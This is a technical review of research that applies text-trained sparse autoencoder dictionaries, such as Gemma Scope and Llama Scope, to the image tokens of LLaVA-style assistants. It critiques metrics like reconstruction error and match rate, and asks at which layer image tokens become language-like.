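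Before the first layer, Gemma models multiply each input embedding by the square root of its dimension ($\sqrt{2304} = 48$ for Gemma 2 2B). Image tokens may enter before or after that multiplication, depending on the assistant's code, and either can work because the projector can learn to compensate. But comparing image tokens from one side of the multiplication with text tokens from the other introduces a 48-fold difference in norm and a 2,304-fold difference in squared error. Activations stored after the first layer, where Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries begin, don't have this problem.

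### A few extreme tokens

Average error can also hide poor reconstruction of most image tokens. Suppose 253 of 256 image tokens have norm 50 and the other three have norm 1,000, and the squared error on each token is 10% of its squared norm. The three large tokens then account for 83% of the total error. FVU has the same problem because these tokens also dominate its denominator. If the dictionary reconstructed those three perfectly and returned zero for all the others, FVU would be only about 17% (taking the mean as zero), even though 99% of the patches were lost.

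*Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports massive norms among both text and perceptual tokens, with larger norms among the perceptual ones, though one of its training setups seemed to have no such perceptual tokens. Many text outliers are easy to exclude because they are special markers. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the start- and end-of-sequence markers when they compute their scores, and Venhoff and colleagues exclude the start marker from their text baseline. An extreme image token may be an ordinary patch that contains useful information, so an experimenter who filters out such tokens should state the threshold and the share of tokens removed. Another option is to report the median relative error per token, which requires no threshold.

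The match rate has the same weakness. A larger norm raises a feature's activation, so the three strongest features may come mainly from a few high-norm patches. Kravets and colleagues counted the distinct image tokens that supplied the strongest activations across all layers of Gemma 2 2B. Out of 256 tokens per picture, they found about 5 with CLIP and about 9 with the vision encoder DINOv2. The counts alone don't show whether these few patches dominate because they have high norms or because they contain the main object.

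### Counts that cannot change

The fraction of features that are active is nearly useless as a measure of fit under a strict Top-K rule, because the rule fixes the number of active features for every token. In Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries, the fraction would be 100/65,536, or 0.15%, for a word, an image patch showing a dog or random noise. It becomes informative only with a threshold rule, which lets the number of active features vary, as in Gemma Scope and the released version of Llama Scope.

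A normal number of active features doesn't guarantee a good fit. A vector in an unfamiliar direction may pass very few thresholds, which produces a short list of features and a poor reconstruction. Judging the fit therefore requires both the fraction of active features and the reconstruction error.

### Features and labels that fit any picture

Some features are active on a large share of all tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of them in their Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. If such features also activate strongly, they can take all three places in the match rate without distinguishing one picture from another. Venhoff and colleagues remove every feature that activates on more than 5% of their images or on more than 0.5% of the text data used to write the labels.

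A frequency filter can also remove good features. People appear in far more than 5% of everyday photographs, so a feature that correctly detected people would fail the 5% test. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* has a similar problem on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The paper removes over-represented features, based on an expected maximum of about 100 occurrences, the number of pictures per class. That maximum suits a feature for a single class, but a feature for animals in general would occur much more often.

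Filtering by frequency doesn't deal with a judge that accepts vague labels. Krojer and colleagues checked a language-model judge against human annotators, although their method uses no dictionary. They look up the stored text activations closest to an image token and have GPT-5 decide whether any of the top five words relates to the patch or to the rest of the picture. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators, who were the researchers themselves, in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68.

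The judge found about 12% of image tokens interpretable even with a projector trained for only 100 steps. It accepted about 38% with a projector trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, compared with 72% for the captioning projector. For the top/bottom projector, the accepted words were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Those words fit almost any photograph, so human agreement with the judge doesn't make them informative.

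Mismatched images are a direct control for this. The experimenter takes the labels from one picture, has the judge score them against another, and subtracts that rate from the original:

$$\Delta\text{MR}_l = \text{MR}_l(\text{own picture}) - \text{MR}_l(\text{other picture})$$

If 60% of pictures match their own labels and 35% match another picture's, only 25 percentage points depend on the particular picture. Venhoff and colleagues don't report how often pictures match another picture's labels. They compute a match rate for the text versions of their examples, but this measures how often the judge accepts labels from relevant text, not how often it accepts irrelevant labels.

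Broad labels can also be removed before scoring. Kravets and colleagues discard descriptions such as "building structure and layout" in a separate test of whether features activate at the right place in the picture, but they don't describe doing so for the match rate. When they compare two projectors, a lenient judge raises both match rates, so the difference between the rates is more informative than either rate alone.

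### Low error without the same meaning

Even if an experiment avoids these problems and finds a low FVU, the labels could still be wrong, as they can be after feature drift. A feature labelled "legal documents" might help reconstruct bright patches accurately just because its direction happens to overlap with one the projector uses for brightness.

In the drift experiments on text, the base dictionary also captured part of the change between base and chat activations by using a different set of features. On tokens with low feature overlap, Galichin and colleagues found that its squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations.

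Low reconstruction error is even weaker evidence when the model was trained to reduce it. Kravets and colleagues add this error to the projector's training loss in some of their models, so a low error at the layers included in that loss mainly shows that the optimisation worked. They test what the features mean separately, by adding or subtracting a feature's direction at selected patches and checking whether the assistant's description of the picture changes accordingly.

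## In a frozen language model, at which layer do image tokens become language-like?

In the frozen Gemma model that Venhoff and colleagues studied, image tokens come to fit the text dictionary around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the dictionary reconstructs them poorly and activates too many features, and the labels of the strongest features match the picture less often. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder's output is fundamentally misaligned with the language model's early layers. The pattern is fairly well supported, but the experiment doesn't establish this explanation.

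### One trainable matrix

The assistant uses a linear projector to connect the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Training updates only the projector, and both models stay frozen. The projector maps each of 256 patch vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 2,304, so it has about 2.4 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the language model.

Freezing the language model keeps the text dictionary valid, so if the dictionary fits image tokens badly, changes to the model during image training can't be the reason. The projector has to do all the adapting, because the model's early layers can't learn a special way to process images and can only use what they learned from text.

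The abstract's claim that the dictionaries stay "perfectly aligned" with the language model is slightly too strong, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on the base model and the assistant uses the chat version. This shouldn't bias the main comparison much, because the text baseline uses the same chat model and dictionaries.

The idea of joining two frozen models with a matrix comes from LiMBeR. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge this in the abstract of the version they presented at a computer vision workshop in June 2025. Their preprint, posted two days later, reports the same result but doesn't mention LiMBeR in its abstract.

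Training followed LLaVA's two stages. The first used 595,000 captioned pictures from Conceptual Captions for one pass, with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. The second used the 665,000 instruction examples from LLaVA-1.5 for three passes, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Because its learning rate was fifty times lower, the second stage may have changed the projector much less than the first.

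| Test | Frozen Gemma 2 2B | Original LLaVA, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about pictures), exact match | 39.6% | – | 62.0% |
| POPE (is this object in the picture?), accuracy | 72.6% | 69.2% | 87% |
| MME, perception | 920 | 832 | 1,506 |
| MME, cognition | 291 | 244 | 302 |
| LLaVA-Bench (open-ended requests), overall | 50.3 | 57.2 | 61.8 |

The frozen assistant performs roughly as well as the original LLaVA and well below LLaVA-1.5. The gap with LLaVA-1.5 can't be attributed to freezing alone, because LLaVA-1.5 also has a larger language model and a two-layer projector. Still, the frozen assistant makes many mistakes. About half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and the assistant's precision of 68.1% and recall of 84.9% imply that it answered yes to about 40% of them.

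The weak scores probably don't explain the late alignment. Kravets and colleagues reused the training recipe with the same encoder and language model, reached 43.0% on GQA and 81.6% on POPE, and still found late alignment.

### Around layer 18

Venhoff and colleagues measured reconstruction error and active fraction on 5,000 examples, which contain about 1.3 million image tokens. These examples come from the instruction data used to train the projector. The projector has only 2.4 million weights, so it can't have memorised much of that data, but held-out pictures would have been a better test.

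Venhoff and colleagues computed the match rate on 1,000 examples. They excluded the text tokens that accompany the picture, because a question that names an object would activate matching features by itself. They applied both frequency filters before choosing the three strongest features.

The logit lens, a simpler tool, uses the model's final prediction step to convert an intermediate activation directly into words. Because that step is built for activations from the last layer, it could make image tokens look increasingly language-like with depth even if they contained word-like information from the start. Venhoff and colleagues avoid this bias by using a separate dictionary for each layer.

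In the early layers, image tokens have a high reconstruction error, a high active fraction, and a low match rate. Through the middle layers, the error and the active fraction fall while the match rate climbs steeply. All three measures converge around layer 18, and Venhoff and colleagues regard the image tokens as fully mapped onto the language model's features from that layer on.

The estimate of around layer 18 comes from reading graphs. The paper sets no threshold for convergence and doesn't give the curves' values in its text, so the result can only place convergence about two-thirds of the way through the model. The paper also doesn't state the dictionaries' width, so the active fractions can't be converted into numbers of features.

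Some of the change could come from norms. Suppose image tokens had norm 200 at every layer, while the norm of text tokens grew from 50 in an early layer to 200 at layer 18. Each dictionary's thresholds suit the text at its layer, so image tokens would be four times too long at the early layer and the right length at layer 18. The reconstruction error and the active fraction could then both improve without any change in the image tokens' direction. Venhoff and colleagues report neither norms nor FVU, so their results don't rule this out.

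The match rate is harder to explain this way. Multiplying an activation by four multiplies every feature's strength by roughly four, which leaves the order unchanged, so the same three labels come out on top. The exception is the filter that removes features active on more than 5% of the images. If a feature counts as active on an image whenever it activates at any of the 256 positions, then a feature that activates at random on one image token in 5,000 already reaches the limit:

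$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{256} \approx 5\%$$

Real activations cluster on particular pictures, so the filter is less strict than that. But in a layer where large norms push many features over their thresholds, the filter could remove good features along with bad ones and lower the match rate. Even so, the match rate is the study's best evidence that image tokens gain word-like content with depth and don't just end up at a better scale.

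### What can change an image token?

The image tokens come right after the start-of-sequence marker and before the question. Attention in Gemma is causal (each position draws only on itself and earlier ones), so the question can't affect the image tokens at any of the 26 layers. Any change in them by layer 18 is therefore part of the model's general processing of the picture, not specific to the question.

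That leaves two sources of change. The MLP sublayers can convert what is already at a position into word-like directions, as some neurons in GPT-J do, and attention can bring in content from earlier patches. If $p$ is the projector's output for a patch, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$x_{18} = p + \sum_{l=1}^{18} (a_l + m_l)$$

How quickly the sum diverges from $p$ depends on how long $p$ is compared with the updates and on whether the updates point in similar directions. Suppose $p$ has length 40 and each of 18 layers adds a vector of length 5 that is perpendicular to it. If the updates are also perpendicular to one another, they add up to a vector of length 21, and $p$ accounts for 78% of the squared length of the sum. If they all point the same way, they add up to a vector of length 90, and $p$ accounts for only 16%.

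If $p$ is long, the sublayers must add many consistent updates, or updates that cancel it, before the dictionary can fit the result. Because the sublayers normalise their input, training does little to keep the projector's output short. Part of the delay could therefore reflect the scale that this projector's output happened to reach in training.

Comparing rows of patches is a way to separate the effect of attention from that of the MLPs. If the patches run row by row from the top left, the first image token can attend only to the opening marker and itself, while the last can attend to all 255 others. If alignment depends on content from other patches, the top rows should align at later layers than the bottom rows. If it depends mostly on the MLPs, all rows should align at about the same layer.

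Venhoff and colleagues average over all 256 positions, so their curves can't distinguish the two. A row-by-row test would also need care, because CLIP has already mixed information between patches and reconstruction error rises over the first part of a sequence even for text.

Much of the change may also occur in the text activations rather than the image tokens. Text activations change a great deal between the word embeddings and the middle layers, as each word picks up information from its context, and each layer's dictionary describes the text at that layer. Image tokens could stay roughly the same until the text activations come to resemble them. Krojer and colleagues found something similar using a different method and other frozen language models. In their results, image tokens at the input and in early layers most resemble text activations from middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16.

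The model may no longer use the image tokens by layer 18. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B in which image tokens stopped influencing the output after the middle layers. If the Gemma model works the same way, later positions have already collected most of the image information they use before the image tokens look like text.

Image tokens may become language-like after that because the late layers prepare a prediction of the next token at every position, including image positions, where the assistant never uses it. The features that make late image tokens look like text might come partly from this unused prediction. This is a guess, but if it is right, a good fit at layer 18 would be little evidence of how the assistant answers questions.

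### Is the encoder's output misaligned with early layers?

Venhoff and colleagues say their result suggests "a fundamental misalignment between ViT outputs and early LLM layers" (the ViT is the vision encoder). They add that the encoder's output seems more naturally aligned with the middle and later layers than with the early ones, even though the projector feeds the early ones.

However, the experiment doesn't compare the encoder's output with the middle layers, because eighteen layers have already changed the image tokens by the time they fit. The curves would look the same if the encoder's output were no closer to the middle layers than to the early ones, and the early layers made the image tokens language-like.

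Two experiments could test the claim more directly. One is to rescale the image tokens from the first layer and encode them with the layer 18 dictionary. The other is to train a projector that inserts image tokens at layer 18 and check whether training needs less data or the model answers more accurately. Krojer and colleagues' finding makes the claim plausible, but it comes from comparing activations across layers, which the dictionary experiment didn't do.

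A linear projector also restricts how image concepts can map to text features. Once the matrix maps 1,024 independent directions of CLIP's space, its mapping of every other direction is fixed. If CLIP represents more than 1,024 concepts through superposition, as it may, no matrix can map each one to an independently chosen text feature, even if the two models represent the same concepts. The matrix's outputs also span at most 1,024 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A two-layer projector like the one in LLaVA-1.5 is less restricted in both respects, so some of the misalignment could come from the choice of projector.

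In practice these limits may not matter much. Venhoff and colleagues trained only for correct answers, so a different matrix might have given equally good answers and image tokens that fit the dictionary better. When Kravets and colleagues added the dictionary's reconstruction error to the training loss, their linear projectors produced image tokens that fit from the first layer. With CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on GQA fell only from 43.0% to 41.0%. The misalignment, at least as the dictionary measures it, therefore isn't fundamental in any strong sense, because a different training loss can remove it.

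The study also lacks a control with a random projector. If randomly projected patches also reached a low reconstruction error by layer 18, the convergence would mostly show that Gemma's layers make any input look more like text. If only the trained projector's image tokens did, the projector would have learned to produce vectors that the early layers can translate. The match rate makes the second explanation more likely, because random vectors have no obvious way to get labels that fit the picture. But it doesn't measure how much of the fall in error depends on training.

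The frozen design supports the claim that a small language model trained only on text can turn linearly projected CLIP patches into representations that its own sparse autoencoder dictionaries can describe, and that this takes about two-thirds of the model's depth. The result may not carry over to larger models or other families. Kravets and colleagues found no late convergence in Llama-3.1-8B.

The frozen-model result doesn't settle what happens in a standard LLaVA, where the language model is also tuned. Instruction tuning could teach the early layers to convert image tokens into language-like representations sooner, or teach the model to use the tokens without converting them. Venhoff and colleagues leave such models to future work.

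### What late recognition costs

If early layers can't use image tokens as they use words, an assistant might lose access to abilities that depend on those layers. *Too Late to Recall*, a follow-up by the same group, tests this for factual knowledge. When a text model answers a question about a named glacier, MLP sublayers in its early layers help retrieve facts at the positions of the name. If an assistant recognises the glacier in a photograph only in its middle layers, those early sublayers have already processed the image tokens by then.

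Venhoff and colleagues compared how well 14 assistants recalled facts about a subject from a picture with how well their underlying language models did from the subject's name. For models trained on images and text from the start, they used the same model for both versions. They first asked each assistant to identify the subject of the picture, discarded the cases it got wrong, and then asked for a fact about the subject. Eleven of the 14 did worse from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of questions correctly, against 30% for its language model, and LLaVA-MORE's Llama-3.1-8B version answered 23%, against 41%.

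For three LLaVA-style models, they then took questions that the language model had answered correctly but the assistant had not. They copied the language model's early MLP outputs for the name into the assistant's early layers, at the position where a gradient-based estimate predicted the most benefit. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Missing early processing therefore seems to cause part of the loss, though the gain over random positions is fairly modest.

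Venhoff and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA-style models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. This resembles the dictionary result, but the classifiers used activations averaged over the question tokens, not the image tokens. They therefore show at which layer the object's identity reaches the question tokens, which can be earlier or later than the layer where the image tokens fit a text dictionary.

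The classifiers were accurate at every layer in two other models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemma-3-12B was trained on images and text together from the start. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, like LLaVA, connects a vision encoder to an existing language model, but its multimodal training covered more than 4 trillion tokens. It answered 28% of the factual questions correctly from pictures, compared with 30% for its language model, so attaching an encoder through an adapter doesn't by itself make recognition late.

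## Does delayed alignment hold for other language models and vision encoders?

Delayed alignment also appears in Gemma 2 9B, and in Gemma 2 2B with vision encoders other than CLIP. But in Llama-3.1-8B, image tokens fit the text dictionary badly at every layer. These results come from nine assistants that Kravets and colleagues trained in the ordinary way as baselines for a modified training method. The Llama result is hard to interpret because it could have several causes that have little to do with how Llama processes images.

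### Nine ordinary assistants

Kravets and colleagues combined three chat models (Gemma-2-2B-it, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) with three vision encoders. Like Venhoff and colleagues, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only a linear projector, in two stages.

DINOv2 and I-JEPA, unlike CLIP, were trained on images without text. I-JEPA was trained to predict its own representation of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. All three encoders produce 256 patch vectors from a 224-pixel image, so the assistants have the same number of image tokens.

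| Language model | Vision encoder | GQA, exact match | POPE, accuracy | MME, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0% | 81.6% | 994 |
| | DINOv2 | 43.5% | 76.6% | 942 |
| | I-JEPA | 40.5% | 74.1% | 907 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6% | 83.1% | 1,198 |
| | DINOv2 | 47.4% | 83.8% | 1,171 |
| | I-JEPA | 44.9% | 78.7% | 1,064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3% | 76.3% | 996 |
| | DINOv2 | 41.0% | 76.6% | 1,015 |
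| | I-JEPA | 39.6% | 75.6% | 884 |

For the dictionary tests they used Gemma Scope with 16,384 features and Llama Scope with 32,768, and ran 1,000 examples through each assistant.

### Late in Gemma, never in Llama

In both Gemma models, image tokens have a high reconstruction error and a high active fraction in the early layers, and approach the values for text only in late layers. Kravets and colleagues call this a replication of the earlier result, but they place convergence in the final layers, while Venhoff and colleagues placed it about two-thirds of the way through, which would be around layer 29 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Kravets and colleagues name no layer for either model, so their results support late convergence but not a fixed relative depth. The encoder could account for some of the difference, since the graphs they cite for this result are for DINOv2 and the original experiment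 used CLIP.

The match rate in Gemma also rises gradually towards the later layers. The modified projector for DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B had on average three times the match rate of the ordinary one. The reported rate is 63% for what is probably the same modified model, so the ordinary model's average would be around 21%. A lenient judge could produce a rate like that from irrelevant labels alone, at least in the early layers. The rise with depth is better evidence of alignment than the rate itself, because the judge is equally lenient at every layer.

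In Llama, image tokens activate too many features and have a high reconstruction error throughout the network, and their match rate stays low. Yet the Llama assistants answer about 76% of POPE's yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get about half, so information about the picture does reach the answer. An assistant can therefore use image tokens without first making them language-like, at least as the text dictionary measures it.

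### The encoder seems to matter little

In the LiMBeR experiments, CLIP's image features produced far better captions than those of BEIT, which was trained without language. If training on captions also made patch vectors more word-like, image tokens from CLIP should fit the text dictionary earlier than those from DINOv2 or I-JEPA.

Kravets and colleagues report no such difference. With Gemma 2 2B, the match rate improves only in later layers whichever encoder they use. They plot all nine combinations but comment on only some of them, and their remarks about Llama's failure refer to the graphs for DINOv2. The claim that the encoder doesn't change the pattern is therefore best supported for Gemma 2 2B, and even there the encoder could shift the improvement by a few layers.

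One reason may be that CLIP's training compares captions with a single summary vector for the whole picture. The projector receives the patch vectors instead, and CLIP's training doesn't require those to resemble words. DINOv2 also does nearly as well as CLIP on GQA with every language model, and I-JEPA is only 1 to 5 points behind the other two. Language supervision in the encoder seems to matter less here than in the LiMBeR experiments, though DINOv2 also differs from BEIT in many ways.

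### Could the dictionary cause the split?

Every Gemma result uses Gemma Scope and every Llama result uses Llama Scope, so any difference between the Gemma and Llama results could come from the sparse autoencoders rather than the language models.

Kravets and colleagues ran text through the same Llama model and dictionaries, and the image tokens never converged with it. The text curves rule out the simplest mistakes, such as using dictionaries from the wrong layers or leaving out a scaling factor, because text would then have fitted badly too. The Llama dictionaries can also represent image tokens in principle, because image tokens from the modified projectors did fit them.

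Width is an unlikely cause. The Llama dictionaries have 8 features per activation dimension, compared with 7.1 for Gemma 2 2B and 4.6 for Gemma 2 9B. He et al. found that wider dictionaries reconstruct text better with the same number of active features, so this difference should favour Llama.

The mismatch between a base-model dictionary and a chat model probably can't account for the failure on images at all 32 layers either, because its effects on text are mild. He et al. tested their base-model dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with about 4,000 chat histories. Except at the last layer, they saw no significant increase in the number of active features or in the loss from splicing in the reconstructions. In a middle layer, splicing in the wider dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the chat model. They caution that chat tasks may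 be less sensitive to errors. Reconstruction error can also worsen while predictions hold up, as it did with Mistral-7B.

The activation rule is a more plausible cause. Gemma Scope learned a threshold for each feature during training, whereas He and colleagues added a single threshold for the whole dictionary after Top-K training. Top-K with $K = 50$ zeroes all but the 50 strongest features, so the rest don't affect the loss however strong they are, and training does little to keep them below any absolute level. On unfamiliar input, the added threshold might let through hundreds of features instead of the usual 50.

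That would give Llama's image tokens too many active features and a poor reconstruction, and it wouldn't affect Gemma. But it can't easily explain the low match rate, which depends only on the three strongest features, because those would be the same under either rule.

### Long image tokens

Norms could explain more of the Llama result. Suppose that, on text, the encoder outputs of irrelevant features are normally distributed around zero, and the threshold lies three standard deviations above it. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 44 irrelevant ones pass by accident:

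$$32{,}768 \times P(Z > 3) \approx 44$$

If an image token points in a similar direction but has three times the norm, the threshold is only one standard deviation above zero:

$$32{,}768 \times P(Z > 1) \approx 5{,}200$$

Each of these features adds its own direction to the reconstructed activation, so the error rises with the fraction of active features. Kravets and colleagues plot raw error, which would grow with activation norm even without the extra features, and they don't report the norms.

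Gemma Scope would react to tokens with large norms in the same way, so this explains the split only if image tokens have larger norms, relative to text tokens, in Llama than in Gemma 2. There is some evidence for this, since Krojer and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was among the models with the largest image-token norms, but they didn't test Gemma 2.

The difference might come partly from how the models scale input embeddings. Gemma multiplies them by about 60 in the 9B model, while Llama doesn't scale them. Suppose a projector's output has norm 40 and a word embedding has norm 1. Without scaling, the image token starts 40 times as long as the word embedding. If Gemma scales only the word embedding, the two start at similar lengths. If it scales the image token too, the projector has to produce a shorter output to get the same result. Kravets and colleagues don't describe where their image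 tokens enter, so this remains a guess.

A large norm could even explain the low match rate. Norm alone barely affects which three features are strongest, but long vectors also change direction more slowly from layer to layer. If Llama's image tokens start out far longer than the updates, then after 32 layers they may still point mostly in the direction the projector gave them. In Gemma, 18 or more layers might be enough to change the image tokens' direction.

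### A poorly trained projector

The benchmark scores suggest another explanation. The Llama assistants do about as well as those built on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, and far worse than those built on Gemma 2 9B. When Kravets and colleagues added the dictionary's reconstruction error to the training loss, the GQA score of the Llama assistant with DINOv2 rose from 41.0% to 51.6%, while the score for Gemma 2 2B fell slightly.

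The frozen Llama model could thus use linearly projected patches much better than the ordinary projector allowed. Ordinary training missed a good solution, perhaps because its settings didn't suit Llama. An unlucky training run is a less likely explanation, since the scores are low with all three encoders. If the projector is the problem, the poor fit is weak evidence about how Llama models treat images in general.

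This explanation may be the same as the one about norms. A loss on raw reconstruction error heavily penalises image tokens with large norms, so it could have improved the answers partly by reducing those norms. It might also have helped by guiding the projector towards directions that Llama can use.

Kravets and colleagues suggest that Llama's representation space is harder for a projector to target without guidance. But the ordinary projector isn't trained to target the dictionary's features, because its loss depends only on the words of the answer. Krojer and colleagues also studied a set of frozen models that included Llama 3 8B, and found that early image tokens resemble text activations from middle layers. The least likely explanation therefore seems to be that Llama models are generally unable to host language-like image tokens.

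### Tests that would separate the causes

| Change to the Llama experiment | Likely cause if image tokens then fit |
|---|---|
| Shrink stored image activations to the norm of text before encoding them | The dictionary reacts to norm |
| Shrink the projector's output before the first layer | Llama turns long tokens too slowly |
| Restore the Top-K rule with $K = 50$ | The threshold added after training |
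| Train a new dictionary for Llama with Gemma Scope's method | The dictionary's training |
| Retrain the projector with other learning rates | Poor projector training |

The first and third changes need only the stored activations. Top-K also removes most of the effect of norm on which features activate, so it should be tested together with shrinking. If Top-K helps and shrinking doesn't, image tokens probably activate too many features because of their direction. The Top-K test would use FVU and the match rate as measures.

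Shrinking the projector's output is more invasive, because it changes everything that Llama computes afterwards. The experimenter would have to check that the model's answers remain about as good. If the image tokens then became language-like in later layers, as they do in Gemma, their initial length would be the best explanation for the whole result.

The clearest way to separate the effect of the language model from that of the dictionary would be to train a Top-K dictionary with an added threshold on Gemma 2 9B and a JumpReLU dictionary on Llama, swapping the kinds used for the two families and using the same text for both. A few layers would be enough, such as one in the middle and one at two-thirds of the depth. If image tokens still converged in Gemma but not in Llama with both kinds of dictionary, the cause would have to be in the language model or the projector.

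Existing dictionaries already allow a better-matched comparison. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies both suites on text and chooses, at each layer, the dictionary whose average number of active features is closest to a common target. It also excludes the first 200 positions of each text, where reconstruction is easier. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Comparing these with the base dictionaries on the same pictures would show directly how much the chat mismatch matters for image tokens.

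### Newer dictionaries

No one appears to have published results yet on how well the newer public text dictionaries fit image tokens. The closest evidence is older and comes from a closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He et al. mention that Anthropic's dictionaries for that model also generalised to image data, but these cover only one middle layer, so they can't show whether alignment came late.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. They trained and evaluated the dictionaries on text, but two changes would help with images. First, they fine-tuned separate dictionaries for each chat model on that model's responses, which removes the mismatch with a base model. Second, they penalised features that activate too often, and report that this can eliminate features active on more than 10% of tokens. This could leave fewer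 such features to crowd out the informative ones in the match rate.

Google's *Gemma explained* says that the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 accept images directly, so the dictionaries could be tested on them without training a projector. But these models learned from images and text together, so a good fit in their early layers wouldn't show that a language model trained only on text processes image tokens the same way. The 270M and 1B versions take only text, so testing them with a new projector would repeat the frozen experiment more closely.

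*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for all layers of seven Qwen models, mostly base versions. Its dictionaries for Qwen3-8B cover 36 layers with 4,096 entries per activation. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model inside the assistant Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct has the same dimensions. The dictionaries would therefore run on its image tokens without modification, but they might not fit, because training on images may have changed the language model.

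*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits* instead trains a new dictionary on one layer of the assistant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) does the same for image tokens in a small Gemma 4 model, with 6,144 features and 50,000 training images. At 280 tokens per image, that is 14 million activations, while each Gemma Scope dictionary was trained on 4 to 16 billion text tokens. A new dictionary for a single layer needs so little training that researchers may see little reason to test an existing one first, although the new features come without labels.

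## Do the activated features describe what is in the picture?

In the middle layers of one small LLaVA-style assistant, most features that often activate on a given kind of picture have labels that fit it. Near the input, the labels are mostly nonsense. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues report this in *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, which they describe as work in progress. They also trained a classifier on the features and say it sorted pictures into 100 classes almost as well as one using the assistant's vision encoder. The classifier is weaker evidence about what the features mean, because it can succeed even if their labels are wrong.

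### An old dictionary and tiny pictures

The assistant is Intel's llava-gemma-2b, from *LLaVA-Gemma* (Hinck, Olson and colleagues, 2024). They attached a CLIP encoder to the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B through a small multi-layer projector and followed LLaVA's two-stage recipe. With CLIP, their 2B model scored 53.1% on GQA and 85.0% on POPE, higher than any of the frozen Gemma 2 2B assistants.

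The dictionaries were trained on the base version of the same language model, but the activations they have to describe come from a model that has also had chat tuning and visual instruction tuning. The transfer failure in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* suggests that chat tuning alone may be enough to make the dictionaries fail. Chen and colleagues report neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active features, so we don't know how well the dictionaries fit the image tokens. They also tried a dictionary trained on the chat model, at layer 12, which removes the mismatch from chat tuning.

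The pictures come from CIFAR-100 and measure 32 by 32 pixels. The assistant enlarges each one and cuts it into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, so each patch covers a square about 1.3 original pixels wide, which is too small to contain a recognisable fin or window. Anything an image token encodes about the object must therefore have come from other patches, through attention in CLIP or in the language model. The pictures are also too small to show whether a feature activates in the right place.

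### From cooking recipes to underwater animals

For each class, Chen and colleagues counted how many of its 100 images each feature occurred on. They dropped features with more than 1,000 occurrences in total and listed the two most frequent of the rest. They don't say how strong an activation must be to count as an occurrence. The table gives shortened labels for the four classes they present, with the number of images in brackets.

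| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | cooking recipes and server deployment (30); international topics (26) | a book called *The Blue Zones* (25); water-related community activities (17) | underwater animals and marine research (88); immersion in water (61) | oceanic fauna (77); the ocean (53) |
| Skyscraper | real estate and office spaces (11); sports teams and community organizations (7) | magnification and inspection (32); physical objects and images (28) | physical structures or buildings (68); character names and storytelling (62) | buildings and structures (87); sports and recreation facilities (61) |
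| Boy | sports teams and community organizations (17); communication (10) | interior design (52); hair styling (25) | traditional clothing (87); family relationships, especially children (83) | clothing (89); parental guidance (60) |
| Cloud | possessive pronouns (4); sports teams and community organizations (3) | weather conditions (24); astronomical events (21) | aerial activities (62); skin aging (59) | divine creation and celestial glory (92); cloud computing (89) |

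By a generous count, one of the eight feature labels at layer 0 fits its image class (office spaces for skyscrapers), compared with six of eight at layer 10. At layer 0, the same feature for sports teams is in the top two for skyscrapers, boys and clouds. The features also become more consistent within a class at later layers. A class's most frequent feature occurs on about 16 of 100 images on average at layer 0, 33 at layer 6, 76 at layer 10 and 86 at layer 12.

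Chen and colleagues picked these four classes out of 100 to illustrate both good and poor classification results, so six in eight is not an estimate for the whole dataset. The labels can also be too broad to identify a class. For example, nothing in the list for boys distinguishes them from girls, and Chen and colleagues remark on how much the features concern clothes and parental care.

The layer numbers may be off by one. Chen and colleagues count 19 layers, but this Gemma model has 18, so they may have counted the input embeddings as a layer. If they also numbered the stored activations that way, each dictionary received activations from one layer too early, and the labels for layer 0 describe the projector's raw output. This mismatch could make the early labels look worse than they should, though it is unlikely to explain all of the improvement by layer 10.

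The frequency filter allows a comparison with other pictures. A feature that passes it occurs on at most 1,000 of the 10,000 images. If the feature for underwater animals occurs on 88 of the 100 dolphin images, it occurs on at most 912 of the other 9,900, or about 9%. It is therefore at least nine times as common on dolphin images as on the others.

The feature seems to respond to sea life in general, as its label suggests, rather than only to dolphins. CIFAR-100 has ten classes of fish and aquatic mammals, and a feature that occurred on 88% of all their images would still pass. In an informal experiment on the same assistant, the layer 12 feature for oceanic fauna was also among the most active on a picture of a coral reef.

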